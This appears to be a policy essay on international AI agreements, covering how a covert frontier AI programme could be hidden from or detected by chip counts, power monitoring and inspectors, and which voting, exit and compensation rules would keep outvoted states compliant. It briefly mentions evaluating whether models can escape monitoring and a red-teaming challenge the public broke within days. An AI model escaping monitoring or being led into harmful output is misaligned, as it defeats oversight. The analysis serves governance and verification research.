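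Programmes that nobody discovered are missing too. Most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected, according to research by Scott Kemp that Miller cites. In June 1983, nearly two years after Saddam secretly revived his programme, the CIA reported that it could not identify a nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. South Korea did not reveal until 2004 that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000.

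These gaps could bias the record either way. If foreign intelligence agencies watch a state more closely after it loses a vote, they will catch more of the outvoted states that cheat, and lost votes will seem more likely to cause secret programmes than they are. But a government that starts a programme after a public defeat knows that others suspect it, so it may hide the work more carefully. In that case, the data may leave out the programmes caused by lost votes.

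## How hard would a secret frontier AI programme be to hide?

Some parts of a secret frontier AI programme would be hard to hide, while others would leave almost no trace. Inspectors caught North Korea because separating plutonium changes the chemistry of the waste. Training an AI model leaves no residue, but it takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws about a kilowatt or more, so 100,000 chips need at least 100 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can photograph buildings and power lines on that scale. At Tarmiya in Iraq, an electricity supply too large for a transformer factory made inspectors suspicious.

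Staff can also reveal a secret programme. Few engineers know how to train a frontier model, and colleagues may notice when several of them change jobs and stop publishing. Insiders exposed both the Soviet biological weapons programme and Taiwan's second attempt to build a nuclear bomb.

Algorithms are much harder to trace, because a better training method is an idea that one person can carry to another country. A finished model is also easy to move. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, may fill terabytes, but anyone with unthrottled access could easily copy them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* A state that stole a model could skip most of the training, but it would still need chips to run many copies or improve the model. Inspectors who want something to count have therefore mostly chosen chips.

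### Chips or buildings?

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips over searching for hidden data centres. They doubt that searches would reliably find a covert site, and they expect developers to get better at training one model across many sites. Advanced chips, however, come from a narrow supply chain. Inspectors would count the chips in declared data centres or at the factories, then use cameras or location-reporting devices to check that the chips had not been moved. The method depends on a complete first count, because it cannot track chips that a state diverted beforehand.

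Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in. Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one suitable device, a secure processor that could be fitted to existing chips, in less than two years. It could, for example, compare a chip's memory with the work its owner had declared. They expected most other methods to need years of research. They warned that inspectors might have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips, since several such sites could take part in one large training run.

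*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification that could check both that declared computing is doing what its owner says and that nobody is using large amounts of undeclared computing. Three layers examine machines, using security features inside the chips, taps on the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so a state would have to defeat all six to avoid discovery.

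The layers that rely on people need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. The Soviet record supports this caution. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, yet it ran for more than fifteen years before the director of one of its institutes defected. The machine-based layers could be more precise, but Baker and colleagues expect states could evade them until researchers make substantial progress.

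*Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), is more optimistic about timing. It concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they tried seriously, even under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. One scheme would install special-purpose hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where they could analyse sensitive records without revealing them.

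| Study | What states could use soon | What would take longer |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors who count chips on site | One add-on device, in under two years; most other methods, after years of research |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Chip features, network taps and sensors, after substantial research |
| Harack and colleagues | Checks on some agreements with existing hardware | Rules on data centres, within a few years of serious effort |

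The years in the table count from the start of a serious effort, and progress by late 2026 was modest. Researchers were still working on methods such as the one in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which checks a chip's declared work against the electric current it draws. How often such a monitor would raise an alarm was among the open questions. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, was recommending that an industry and government consortium build a fully verifiable data centre, in IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*

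*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a 1 December 2026 overview by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training now would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. This would be expensive but relatively easy to check, because a data centre that is switched off uses almost no power.

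Cheating inside declared data centres may be as serious a problem as hidden data centres. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that robust audits of how AI companies use their computing could limit the error to about 6%, even if the companies tried to mislead the auditors. For a large company, 6% could be a great many chips, which a secret programme could use without smuggling any.

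### How much could a state divert?

The most detailed estimates of hidden computing come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that published its Plan A scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040 and make all AI research public. A supplement on covert projects estimates how much computing China could divert without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation, if China began a competent effort one year before the deal. The supplement's 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing.

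Their median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is about 0.75% of the world total in the scenario, which is about 200 million at the start of 2029.

These shares are small, but they represent a large amount of computing power. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 1.5 million H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, a common compute threshold, in about two days. A limit on the size of training runs would therefore not constrain a hidden project with this many chips.

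The AI Futures Project claims that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because computing power drives AI progress and the monitored projects would have far more of it. In one version of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while openly monitored research has around 100 million, or 200 times as many.

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short online summary, reports that the plan would track 98.5% of chips. The remaining 1.5% would be about 3 million H100-equivalents in 2029, twice the median estimate for a hidden project. The figures are compatible if the untracked chips include lost or miscounted ones as well as any that a state diverted. Diverted chips would make up half of the untracked total at the median estimate and nearly all of it at the top of the interval. A state could run a secret programme entirely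 on untracked chips, so the 98.5% figure is not the probability of catching one.

The decade estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The state starts diverting chips only about a year before the deal.
- The United States carries out its side competently.
- Governments hold back new algorithms and let AI improve mainly through more computing, which a hidden project cannot copy.
- Verification technology is ready within one or two years.
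- For about ten years, nobody can produce large amounts of computing that inspectors cannot track.

The estimate of diverted computing does not account for the chance that the project is discovered after it starts. One of the plan's defenders thinks other states would very likely find a project of that size even without better technology, but would be more confident if they had it. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026) writes that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

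### Objections to the decade

The assumption about the starting date looks weak. Talks on a deal this large would probably last more than a year, and a government that expected to lose an argument over AI would have reason to divert chips before the talks ended, as insurance. Iraq and North Korea had both done years of undeclared work before inspectors first looked for it.

Critics have also asked what would stop a hidden project from rediscovering the algorithms that everyone else had agreed not to pursue. The plan's defenders answer that most research needs large experiments, which a project with few chips cannot run. Another critic agrees that most algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, but says the plan does little to stop a small laboratory from finding a new method that doesn't depend on it. Such a discovery would undermine any agreement based on counting chips, and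 nobody can estimate well how likely it is.

Under Plan A, the world keeps building data centres that inspectors can see, but the rules keep most of them from being used for the research that would speed up AI the most. Tom Davidson, a researcher whom Larsen cites, worries that governments could quickly switch them to that research if the agreement collapsed. A stricter limit on computing would reduce this danger, but it would also shrink the monitored projects' lead over a hidden one.

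The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff wrote the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, takes the stricter approach and would halt the race to superintelligence outright. MIRI's response to the objection that countries would cheat is that its agreement would make large covert projects harder. A halt would leave cheats less legitimate activity to hide behind. But it would also give up the advantage Plan A relies on most, because compliant projects would no longer be pulling ahead of covert ones.

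### What chip smuggling shows

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so smuggling offers a partial test of how well governments can track chips. *Covert Compute* (2026), a study of public records by the investigative non-profit C4ADS, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025.

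At the universities' average price of about $30,000 per chip, the shipments would have contained fewer than 500 chips. C4ADS also examined Megaspeed, a company in Singapore whose ultimate owners may have ties to China. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Even if all that hardware had been chips at the same price and had gone to China, the total would have been about 150,000 chips, a tenth of the AI Futures Project's median.

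Other analysts put the total far higher. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause of Jensen Huang's departure* reports their claim that up to 1.5 million banned Nvidia chips, drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, had reached China. The plan's median for a hidden project is also 1.5 million, but in H100-equivalents, and a newer Nvidia chip does the work of more than one H100. The world also had far less AI computing in 2026 than the 200 million H100-equivalents that the scenario assumes for 2029. If the analysts are right, China had already obtained a larger share of the world's AI computing than the supplement expects a hidden project to get.

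The gap between a few hundred documented chips and a claimed 1.5 million shows how poor the public evidence is. C4ADS says its own figures almost certainly understate the true volume, because they count only chips named in the available documents. The analysts' figure is an upper limit and could be far too high.

A published AI model can carry traces of the hardware used to build it, but a secret programme would not publish its models. In November 2026, researchers found signs in Chinese AI models that developers had used Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Later that month, *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* (Haslam, 2026) reported that banned equipment had turned up in a Chinese data centre.

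Smuggling is an imperfect guide to what would happen under a treaty. American officials have no right to inspect Chinese data centres, but treaty inspectors would, and the buyers had to deceive American exporters but not their own government. Many buyers also used the chips for ordinary commercial work, which made the chips easier to notice. The smuggling record shows that chips get past export controls in numbers outsiders cannot measure well, but it is weaker evidence of whether a state could keep a large number of them running in secret for years under inspection.

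### Why compute thresholds weaken

Even a perfect count of chips would become less useful as algorithms improved. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that it had trained most of the models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes much of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, though he still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

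According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss some capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering it to 10²⁵. McCandlish thought this would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the proposal more credible.

If regulators lowered the threshold, they would soon have to lower it again. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in just over two years. Each time the threshold fell, smaller data centres would also be able to reach it. At the rate used above, 5,000 H100s would need about nineteen months for a run of 10²⁶ operations but only two months for one of 10²⁵. Baker and colleagues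 designed their layers to oversee thousands of chips running for several months, so a few more years of progress could put important training runs below the scale the layers cover.

Training has also become harder to summarise in one number. After a model has learned from text, developers improve it through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives feedback. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) uses Kaplan's data to show that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text before that stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit based on the first stage alone would have treated them as nearly the same model.

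Anthropic proposes to judge models by several measures, including what they can do, whether they can escape monitoring and how much they contribute to building new AI. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal work. These evaluations would measure the danger from known models better than counting computing operations does, but they would not help against a secret programme, because evaluators cannot test a model they do not know about. Regulators may therefore need capability tests for declared models and chip counts for undeclared ones, even though the counts are becoming less informative.

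Members of the online forum LessWrong quickly applied the news to Plan A. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) argued that the plan could safely make algorithms public only if inspectors monitored every cluster of chips large enough to use them, and that unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough. Another member concluded that a pause could not last as long as Plan A assumed. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered only most of its models, so the most capable ones might have used more than 10²⁶ operations. In Nesov's view, what matters is how much computing the dangerous capabilities need.

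Nesov is right that the disclosure does not settle how much compute a dangerous model would need. But a hidden project of the size the AI Futures Project expects could already exceed 10²⁶ operations within days. The disclosure matters more for much smaller projects, which inspectors would be less likely to find.

### How quickly would inspectors have to find it?

Other states took nearly ten years to discover Iraq's programme and about twenty to discover Libya's. AI has gone from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to the systems of late 2026 in about four years. Progress may also be speeding up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the two years before.

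Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that, since early 2026, OpenAI's models' errors in predicting a fixed set of the company's own code have fallen about seven times faster than they did from 2022 to 2025. Measures of what models can do have not accelerated as much, according to Radar Digital, and researchers disagree about why. By either measure, AI could advance most of the way from one generation to a very different one during a three-year detection lag like the one in North Korea.

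If the decade estimate is right, inspectors could take several years to find a hidden project and still be in time. But the estimate depends heavily on how fast the project improves its algorithms. If they became three times more efficient every year while everyone else stood still, the project would make up a 200-fold disadvantage in computing in just under five years. Both assumptions are generous to the project, because it would have few chips for experiments and its rivals would keep building data centres, but inspectors still should not plan on having the full decade.

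For a secret frontier AI programme, the date of discovery matters as much as the chance of it. The earlier model of hiding covers only whether a state is discovered, not when. A treaty regime that was almost certain to expose a programme in its sixth year might not deter a government that expected to win in the fifth.

A secret AI programme would in some ways be harder to hide from inspectors than a nuclear one. Very few companies can make leading AI chips, whereas many countries have uranium deposits. A hidden project might need hundreds of thousands of those chips and a constant supply of power, while a bomb needs only kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Uranium can also be stored indefinitely, but a secret stock of chips falls further behind each time the rest of the world buys a new generation.

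In other ways, a secret AI programme would be easier to hide than a nuclear one. Weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses, so finding it in an undeclared building is strong evidence of a violation, but companies everywhere use AI chips for lawful work. Chips would also be harder to account for. The IAEA needed about two years to check South Africa's uranium, even with the government's cooperation and only one main plant to examine. An AI inspectorate would have to track chips worldwide, and an error of 1.5% in its count could conceal the whole programme.

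Satellites spotted preparations for nuclear tests in the Kalahari and at Pokhran, but a state can test an AI model inside an ordinary data centre. Discovery might also come too late to undo the work. After Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor, Iraq had to find another route to a bomb. An attack on a secret data centre would destroy the chips, but a copy of the model could survive elsewhere.

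## Which voting and exit rules would keep an outvoted state in an AI agreement?

Inspectors may find a secret AI programme too late to undo it, so an approval regime would depend heavily on outvoted states choosing to stay and obey. Its voting and exit rules would determine which states are outvoted and what they could do next. The main proposals for AI agreements differ widely on both sets of rules.

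### Who would decide

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, decisions are made by consensus in an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations may start only after an American and a Chinese inspector at the site have both approved it in writing. The Council can amend the treaty for every member. Other states may suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council doesn't have to adopt their proposals.

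Neither the United States nor China could be outvoted under these rules, while the other members would have to obey decisions on which they had no vote. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs the Council's consensus, so either power could also refuse one on its own territory. To partly make up for this, both governments would receive everything the draft's technical staff learn, and each would be expected to run its own intelligence effort.

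The AI Futures Project's Plan A also rests on agreement between the two powers, but with much less procedure. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, describes a ceiling on AI capabilities that both countries raise together and at the same rate. Other countries become "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth these create. There is no global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies while everyone could check what the others were doing, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo.

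In the scenario, a Chinese company wants to build AI in 2031 that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators approve, but American regulators think it too dangerous, and the two countries' leaders bargain and threaten until Xi Jinping accepts a ban that also binds the United States. More generally, the AI Futures Project expects countries to ban whatever "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers unsafe. Nobody would count these votes, so a state could always dispute that it had lost.

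Finke proposes an agreement that would last five years, during which a new organisation would draw up conditions for relaxing the limits on training. If the members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

The main alternative to a pair of vetoes is a weighted vote. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) takes as its model the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can.) The United States began with 60.1% of Intelsat's votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5% however many states joined. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the US votes plus another 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets and launches,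 the extra share fell to 8.5% after sixty days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so the European members could delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts these rules to a joint AI project led by democracies. The United States would get 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding members. Forethought argues that giving other countries real influence over a few decisions would bring most of the benefits of an international project.

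The proposal's details would leave those countries with less influence than this suggests. Its list of major decisions does not include permission for a member to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project, so on a plain reading the United States could grant or refuse that permission alone. The draft treaty text at the end of the proposal also leaves out the founding members' separate vote. If only the founders' shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 67, or about 78%, and could also make the major decisions alone.

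| Proposal | Who decides on scale-up | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, by consensus | The existing limits stay |
| AI Futures Project | Mainly the United States and China, by bargaining | No set procedure |
| Finke | All members, or a designated group of them | The agreement ends after five years unless members extend it |
| Forethought | A weighted vote, with 52% for the United States | The United States settles most questions; major proposals need two-thirds |

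The rule for a deadlock matters as much as who votes. A deadlock under the MIRI draft leaves the limits in place, which favours a state that wants a halt. A deadlock under Finke's plan eventually lifts that plan's limits, so a state that wants to scale up can reject every condition and wait.

However, the cautious state's advantage under the MIRI draft may not last. If the draft's ban on research into better algorithms fails, an unchanged limit will become looser in practice, and tightening it requires both powers' consent. The head of the technical staff can tighten the rules immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

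### A five-state example

Suppose five states must decide whether to let AI training scale up. States A and B each hold 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, C and D hold 7% each, and E holds 6%. For each of four rules, the table shows the largest share of capacity that opponents could hold when the motion passes and the largest share that supporters could hold when it fails.

| Rule | Motion passes: largest share opposed | Motion fails: largest share in favour |
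|---|---|---|
| Majority of states | 80% (A and B) | 80% (A and B) |
| At least 60% of votes, weighted by capacity | 40% (A or B) | 54% (A or B, with C and D) |
| Consensus | 0% | 94% (all but E) |
| Consent of both A and B | 20% (C, D and E) | 60% (A or B, with C, D and E) |

With one vote per state, the three smallest states, C, D and E, can approve scale-up when A and B both oppose it, or stop it when both want it, even though A and B could most easily ignore them. Under consensus, no state has to accept a scale-up it opposes, but E can stop everyone else, which would give both A and B a reason to go ahead without E.

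The 60% rule is closer than it looks to requiring the consent of both A and B. The five states can vote in 32 different ways, and the two rules give different results in only two of them, when C, D and E all join one large state in supporting a motion that the other opposes. The motion then passes under the 60% rule but fails if both A and B must consent. If the motion needed more than 60%, the two rules would give the same result in every case.

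Weighted votes also depend on how members measure the weights. If A held 75% of the capacity, it could pass any motion alone. States could gain votes by building data centres, so the rule would reward the expansion the agreement is meant to control. Intelsat based votes on international telephone use, but its founders also counted domestic calls of more than 2,000 km, which Forethought notes raised the American share.

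Every rule frustrates some states, but the rules differ in which states they frustrate and whether those states could defect. A or B could resume a frontier programme in data centres it already had. E could do little with 6%, although small states might pool what they have. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that "bridge powers" outside the United States and China could probably produce frontier models together within a few years, though keeping up would take much more investment. A state with few chips may also control something that chipmakers need. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, whose machines the leading chip factories cannot currently replace.

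The table's two columns of percentages also represent different dangers, because the frustrated states are those that wanted to scale up when a motion fails and those that wanted a halt when it passes.

On these numbers, consensus best protects states from a scale-up they oppose, but it lets E block everyone else. Requiring the consent of both A and B is the next best rule, because the opponents of a motion that passes hold at most 20% of the world's capacity. However, either A or B can veto a motion the other supports, which leaves a state with 40% of that capacity blocked without having been outvoted.

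All this assumes that the limits stay unless members vote to raise them. If they instead expired unless every member renewed them, E alone could end them, even if states with 94% of the capacity wanted to keep them. Finke's plan has this weakness unless the members let a smaller group decide.

### How hard should it be to leave?

The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal. During that time the departing state must hand over or disable every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover practically every data centre built for AI.

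A state that left could still face what the draft calls "protective actions" if credible evidence showed that it was working towards superintelligence. Other states could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The draft allows force only as a last resort, forbids using it to take territory or change a government, and requires the attacker to say publicly what would end the attack.

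A state outvoted on scale-up would therefore gain nothing by leaving lawfully, since it would lose the chips it wanted to use. A small state would probably have to comply. It is less clear who would collect the chips if China or the United States left, because the only state strong enough to try would be threatening a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues concede that the consequences of leaving the NPT did not stop North Korea. As written, the draft's harshest terms would work best against members that have no vote on the Council.

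Finke would require a departing state to give only four months' notice and would let it keep its chips. He bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to catch up with the members and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice straight away could be free of the limits before the outsider was ready. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 agreements in Koremenos and Nau's data require longer notice.

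This clause protects members against an outsider, and any help it gives an outvoted minority is incidental. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave the clause out. A determined state would still have legal arguments under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The Convention allows a state to withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause if all parties consent, or if an unforeseen change has removed an essential basis of the state's consent and radically transformed its remaining obligations. Losing a vote under a procedure the state had accepted would hardly count as unforeseen.

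A departing member could also act faster than construction times suggest, because it might already have data centres full of chips and could start a forbidden training run on the day its notice ended. The notice period would then have to be long enough for the others to respond, by resuming their own research or cutting off supplies. This is the usual argument for long notice where members are tempted to cheat, and it supports a period of more than four months.

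Strict exit terms can push a state into hiding its programme. In the last row of the earlier model's table, others had only a 0.1 chance of stopping an open programme, so the state left. Suppose that having to surrender its chips and the threat of force raise this chance to 0.9. Leaving is then worth −6.2 and complying 3, but hiding, with a 0.3 chance of discovery, is still worth 5.7, so the state hides. It complies if better inspection raises the chance of discovery to 0.5. Without good inspection, the only effect of strict exit terms may be that the other members lose the warning an open departure would have given them.

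Strict terms may also discourage states from joining. The MIRI draft limits this problem by allowing protective actions against non-members, so a state could not escape them by staying out. That might persuade a small country to join, but a great power could reasonably prefer to stay out, since it would keep its chips unless others managed to take them.

A state that can leave in four months is more willing to sign and has less need for a secret programme, but the other members must plan for its departure from the day they join. For A and B, the best compromise is probably a long notice period with inspections until the last day, because nobody could force them to surrender their chips.

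### Paying the losers

Most of the proposals offer something to states that give up frontier training. Under Forethought's plan, even non-members would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share 10% of the project's equity, half divided equally among countries and half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, each would get less than 0.03% of the equity from the equal half. That could still be worth a great deal if AI transformed the world economy.

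These benefits depend on a country remaining "in good standing", which the members would decide by vote. A state that had lost one vote could therefore lose its benefits in another. To reassure it, the agreement would have to define in advance which breaches end a country's benefits, and make clear that opposition alone is not a breach.

A share of the wealth suits a state that wanted AI for economic growth, but does much less for one that feared military inferiority or dependence on a rival's systems. As in the earlier model, benefits also deter secret programmes less than they deter open exit.

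Compensation goes only to the states that lose from a particular decision. Members could pay a state for data centres it had to leave idle, or offer it time on a shared one. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A would cap economic growth through a trade in computing permits. In such a market, a country could sell the permits it did not use. In the model, a payment worth 2.7 would make complying as attractive as hiding when the chance of discovery is 0.3.

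However, a state might then propose training runs it did not want so that others would pay it to give them up. The largest payments would tend to go to the states with the most believable threats. American critics made a similar complaint about the 1994 deal with North Korea. A fixed formula, agreed before anyone knows who will lose, would reduce this problem, though members would still argue over what an unbuilt AI system would have been worth.

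### Another chance to win

A fixed review date costs less than compensation and restores some of an outvoted state's hope of winning. In the model, when a secret programme has a 30% chance of being discovered, a state would wait for the review instead of running one if it thought it had more than about a 27% chance of winning the later vote. This threshold ignores any losses from delay.

Intelsat is an encouraging precedent. European governments accepted American dominance in 1964 partly because the United States promised to negotiate permanent rules later. Talks began in 1969, and the rules that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and gave members a procedure for setting up separate systems.

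The Europeans could wait because everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink. An outvoted state in an AI agreement might expect its rival's lead to grow. Forethought's draft provides for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner, but by then the leading country might no longer need anyone's consent. Reviews would have to start early and be frequent to be of much use, and the MIRI draft suggests that even its three-year interval may need shortening.

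Frequent renewal dates also have drawbacks. Finke warns that developers who expected an agreement to lapse would spend its last months preparing to expand, and that the renewal decision would attract lobbying. Developers would have less reason to prepare if the limits stayed in force unless members changed them at a review.

An appeal on the safety evidence would let a state reopen a decision without waiting for a review. The MIRI draft has no independent appeal. A state that receives a complaint from another member has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to clarify the matter. If that does not resolve the complaint, the complaining member can ask the Executive Council to help settle it. A country whose training run the United States had refused would therefore appeal to a body on which the United States holds a veto.

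An independent panel would need a question it could answer. Finke considers asking experts how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but notes that governments might weigh unemployment, misuse and rogue AI differently from the experts and from one another. Members might instead ask something narrower and easier to judge, such as whether a capable model can withstand a fixed period of attack by paid testers.

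Even a narrow test can mislead. In a trial that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A panel might therefore approve a model that would have failed a longer test, so a state that wanted a halt should also be able to appeal.

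Appeals work best when members disagree about facts. If a state already accepts the evidence of danger but wants the technology for its army, a panel that confirms the danger will not change its mind.

### Chips that a rival can switch off

The MIRI draft's notes mention several hardware measures to make withdrawal harder. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's AI chips. New chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Members could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. The treaty text includes none of these measures.

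Plan A relies on such a threat, which its supporters call mutually assured compute destruction. It needs one because the world would keep building data centres during the deal. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that if the deal then broke down, the race to superintelligence would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried the plan. Kokotajlo therefore wants the data centres built under the deal to be destroyed if it collapses.

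If A and B each had a switch that could shut down the other's chips, neither could safely ignore the other's objection, so a 60% vote would work much like a rule requiring both to consent. An outvoted power would have less to gain from leaving, but it would have a new way to retaliate.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, argues that both governments would worry about misuse of the switches. China might gain by destroying everyone's chips if its economy depended on them less than America's did. An unstable leader might act for reasons unrelated to AI. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would disagree about whether a training run is dangerous, so neither side could be sure what would provoke the other. The critique concludes that the two countries would want a procedure for settling disputes before accepting such a risk.

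Both sides would also have to trust the devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending data through two security chips, one made by each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Each bloc could also make the tamper-proof casing for the other's chips. Aarne and Petrie advise against letting one bloc alone make the processor that controls operating licences, because a hidden flaw might let that bloc restrict the other's chips unexpectedly. Inspectors who examined one in every thousand finished devices would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. Countries outside the two blocs could trust this system only if they believed that the blocs would not collude, which C, D and E might well doubt.

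### A state that wanted a halt

Most of these remedies suit a state that wanted to scale up. A share of the profits will not reassure a government that expects a new system to kill its citizens, and a review in three years will not help if the catastrophe happens before then.

The MIRI draft would protect such a government well if it were American or Chinese, because either country could refuse to raise the limits. It would protect other members mainly against cheating. Any member may take protective action against work that violates the treaty, but a training run approved by the Council would probably not count as a violation. A nuclear-armed member without a Council seat, as Russia or India would be at first, could not vote against the run or lawfully stop it.

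Delay would help a state in this position more than money would. The rules could let an objecting member postpone a training run while independent evaluators examined the evidence. Finke's plan to raise the limit in small steps would also give such a state several chances to object before the most dangerous run. The postponement would need an end date, or it would become a veto. The agreement could adapt Intelsat's sixty-day rule, requiring broad support for a motion at first and somewhat less after a set period, unless the evaluators had found new signs of danger in the meantime.

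Access to a switch would give a frightened government an alternative to bombing a data centre. But if any member could use one alone, the agreement would in effect require consensus, and E could again stop everyone. Forethought proposes giving the leaders of all founding members access to switches in the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. How much this would protect a worried founder depends on whether it could use a switch without the others' agreement. The same plan would divide an encrypted copy of the model among the founders, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it. This is a more moderate safeguard, because blocking use of the model would take a sizeable minority of founders rather than just one.

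### Would a great power accept a vote it could lose?

According to the critique of Plan A, China is unlikely to give other democracies any real say, because they might outvote it. The United States and China can deadlock if only they vote, but letting other countries break the tie requires one of the two to trust them. Soviet diplomats objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds.

Past institutions mostly support this objection. *Lit review of some international organisations* traces a shift from unanimity towards majority and weighted voting between the nineteenth century and 1945, but the UN's founders still gave the permanent members of the Security Council a veto. Under Intelsat's early rules, other members could block important decisions the United States wanted but could never impose one on it. The United States later accepted a 40% cap on its voting share, but only after Intelsat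 had built the kind of satellite network the country wanted. Intelsat's technology was also mainly commercial, and armed forces had set up their own satellite systems.

The AI Futures Project replies to the critique that research transparency and case-by-case bargaining would improve on the present race even without a formal voting rule, and it invites critics to suggest a better structure. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose officials coordinated constantly without trusting each other. That alliance had a common enemy and broke down soon after the enemy's defeat, so it is a discouraging model for a deal that must last a decade. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at only 5–20%.

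Great powers might still accept binding votes on narrower questions, such as whether a model had passed an agreed test or whether inspectors could enter a building. In the 1990s, countries gave up their veto over trade rulings. They had much less at stake than they would in an AI agreement, but their decision suggests that governments will sometimes let others judge the facts of a case while keeping control over the rules.

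Giving each of the two powers a veto over scale-up itself therefore seems almost unavoidable. The states overruled would then be smaller ones or ones with no vote. Benefits, early reviews and independent appeals could make staying worthwhile for many of them, and the two powers could enforce strict exit terms on the rest.

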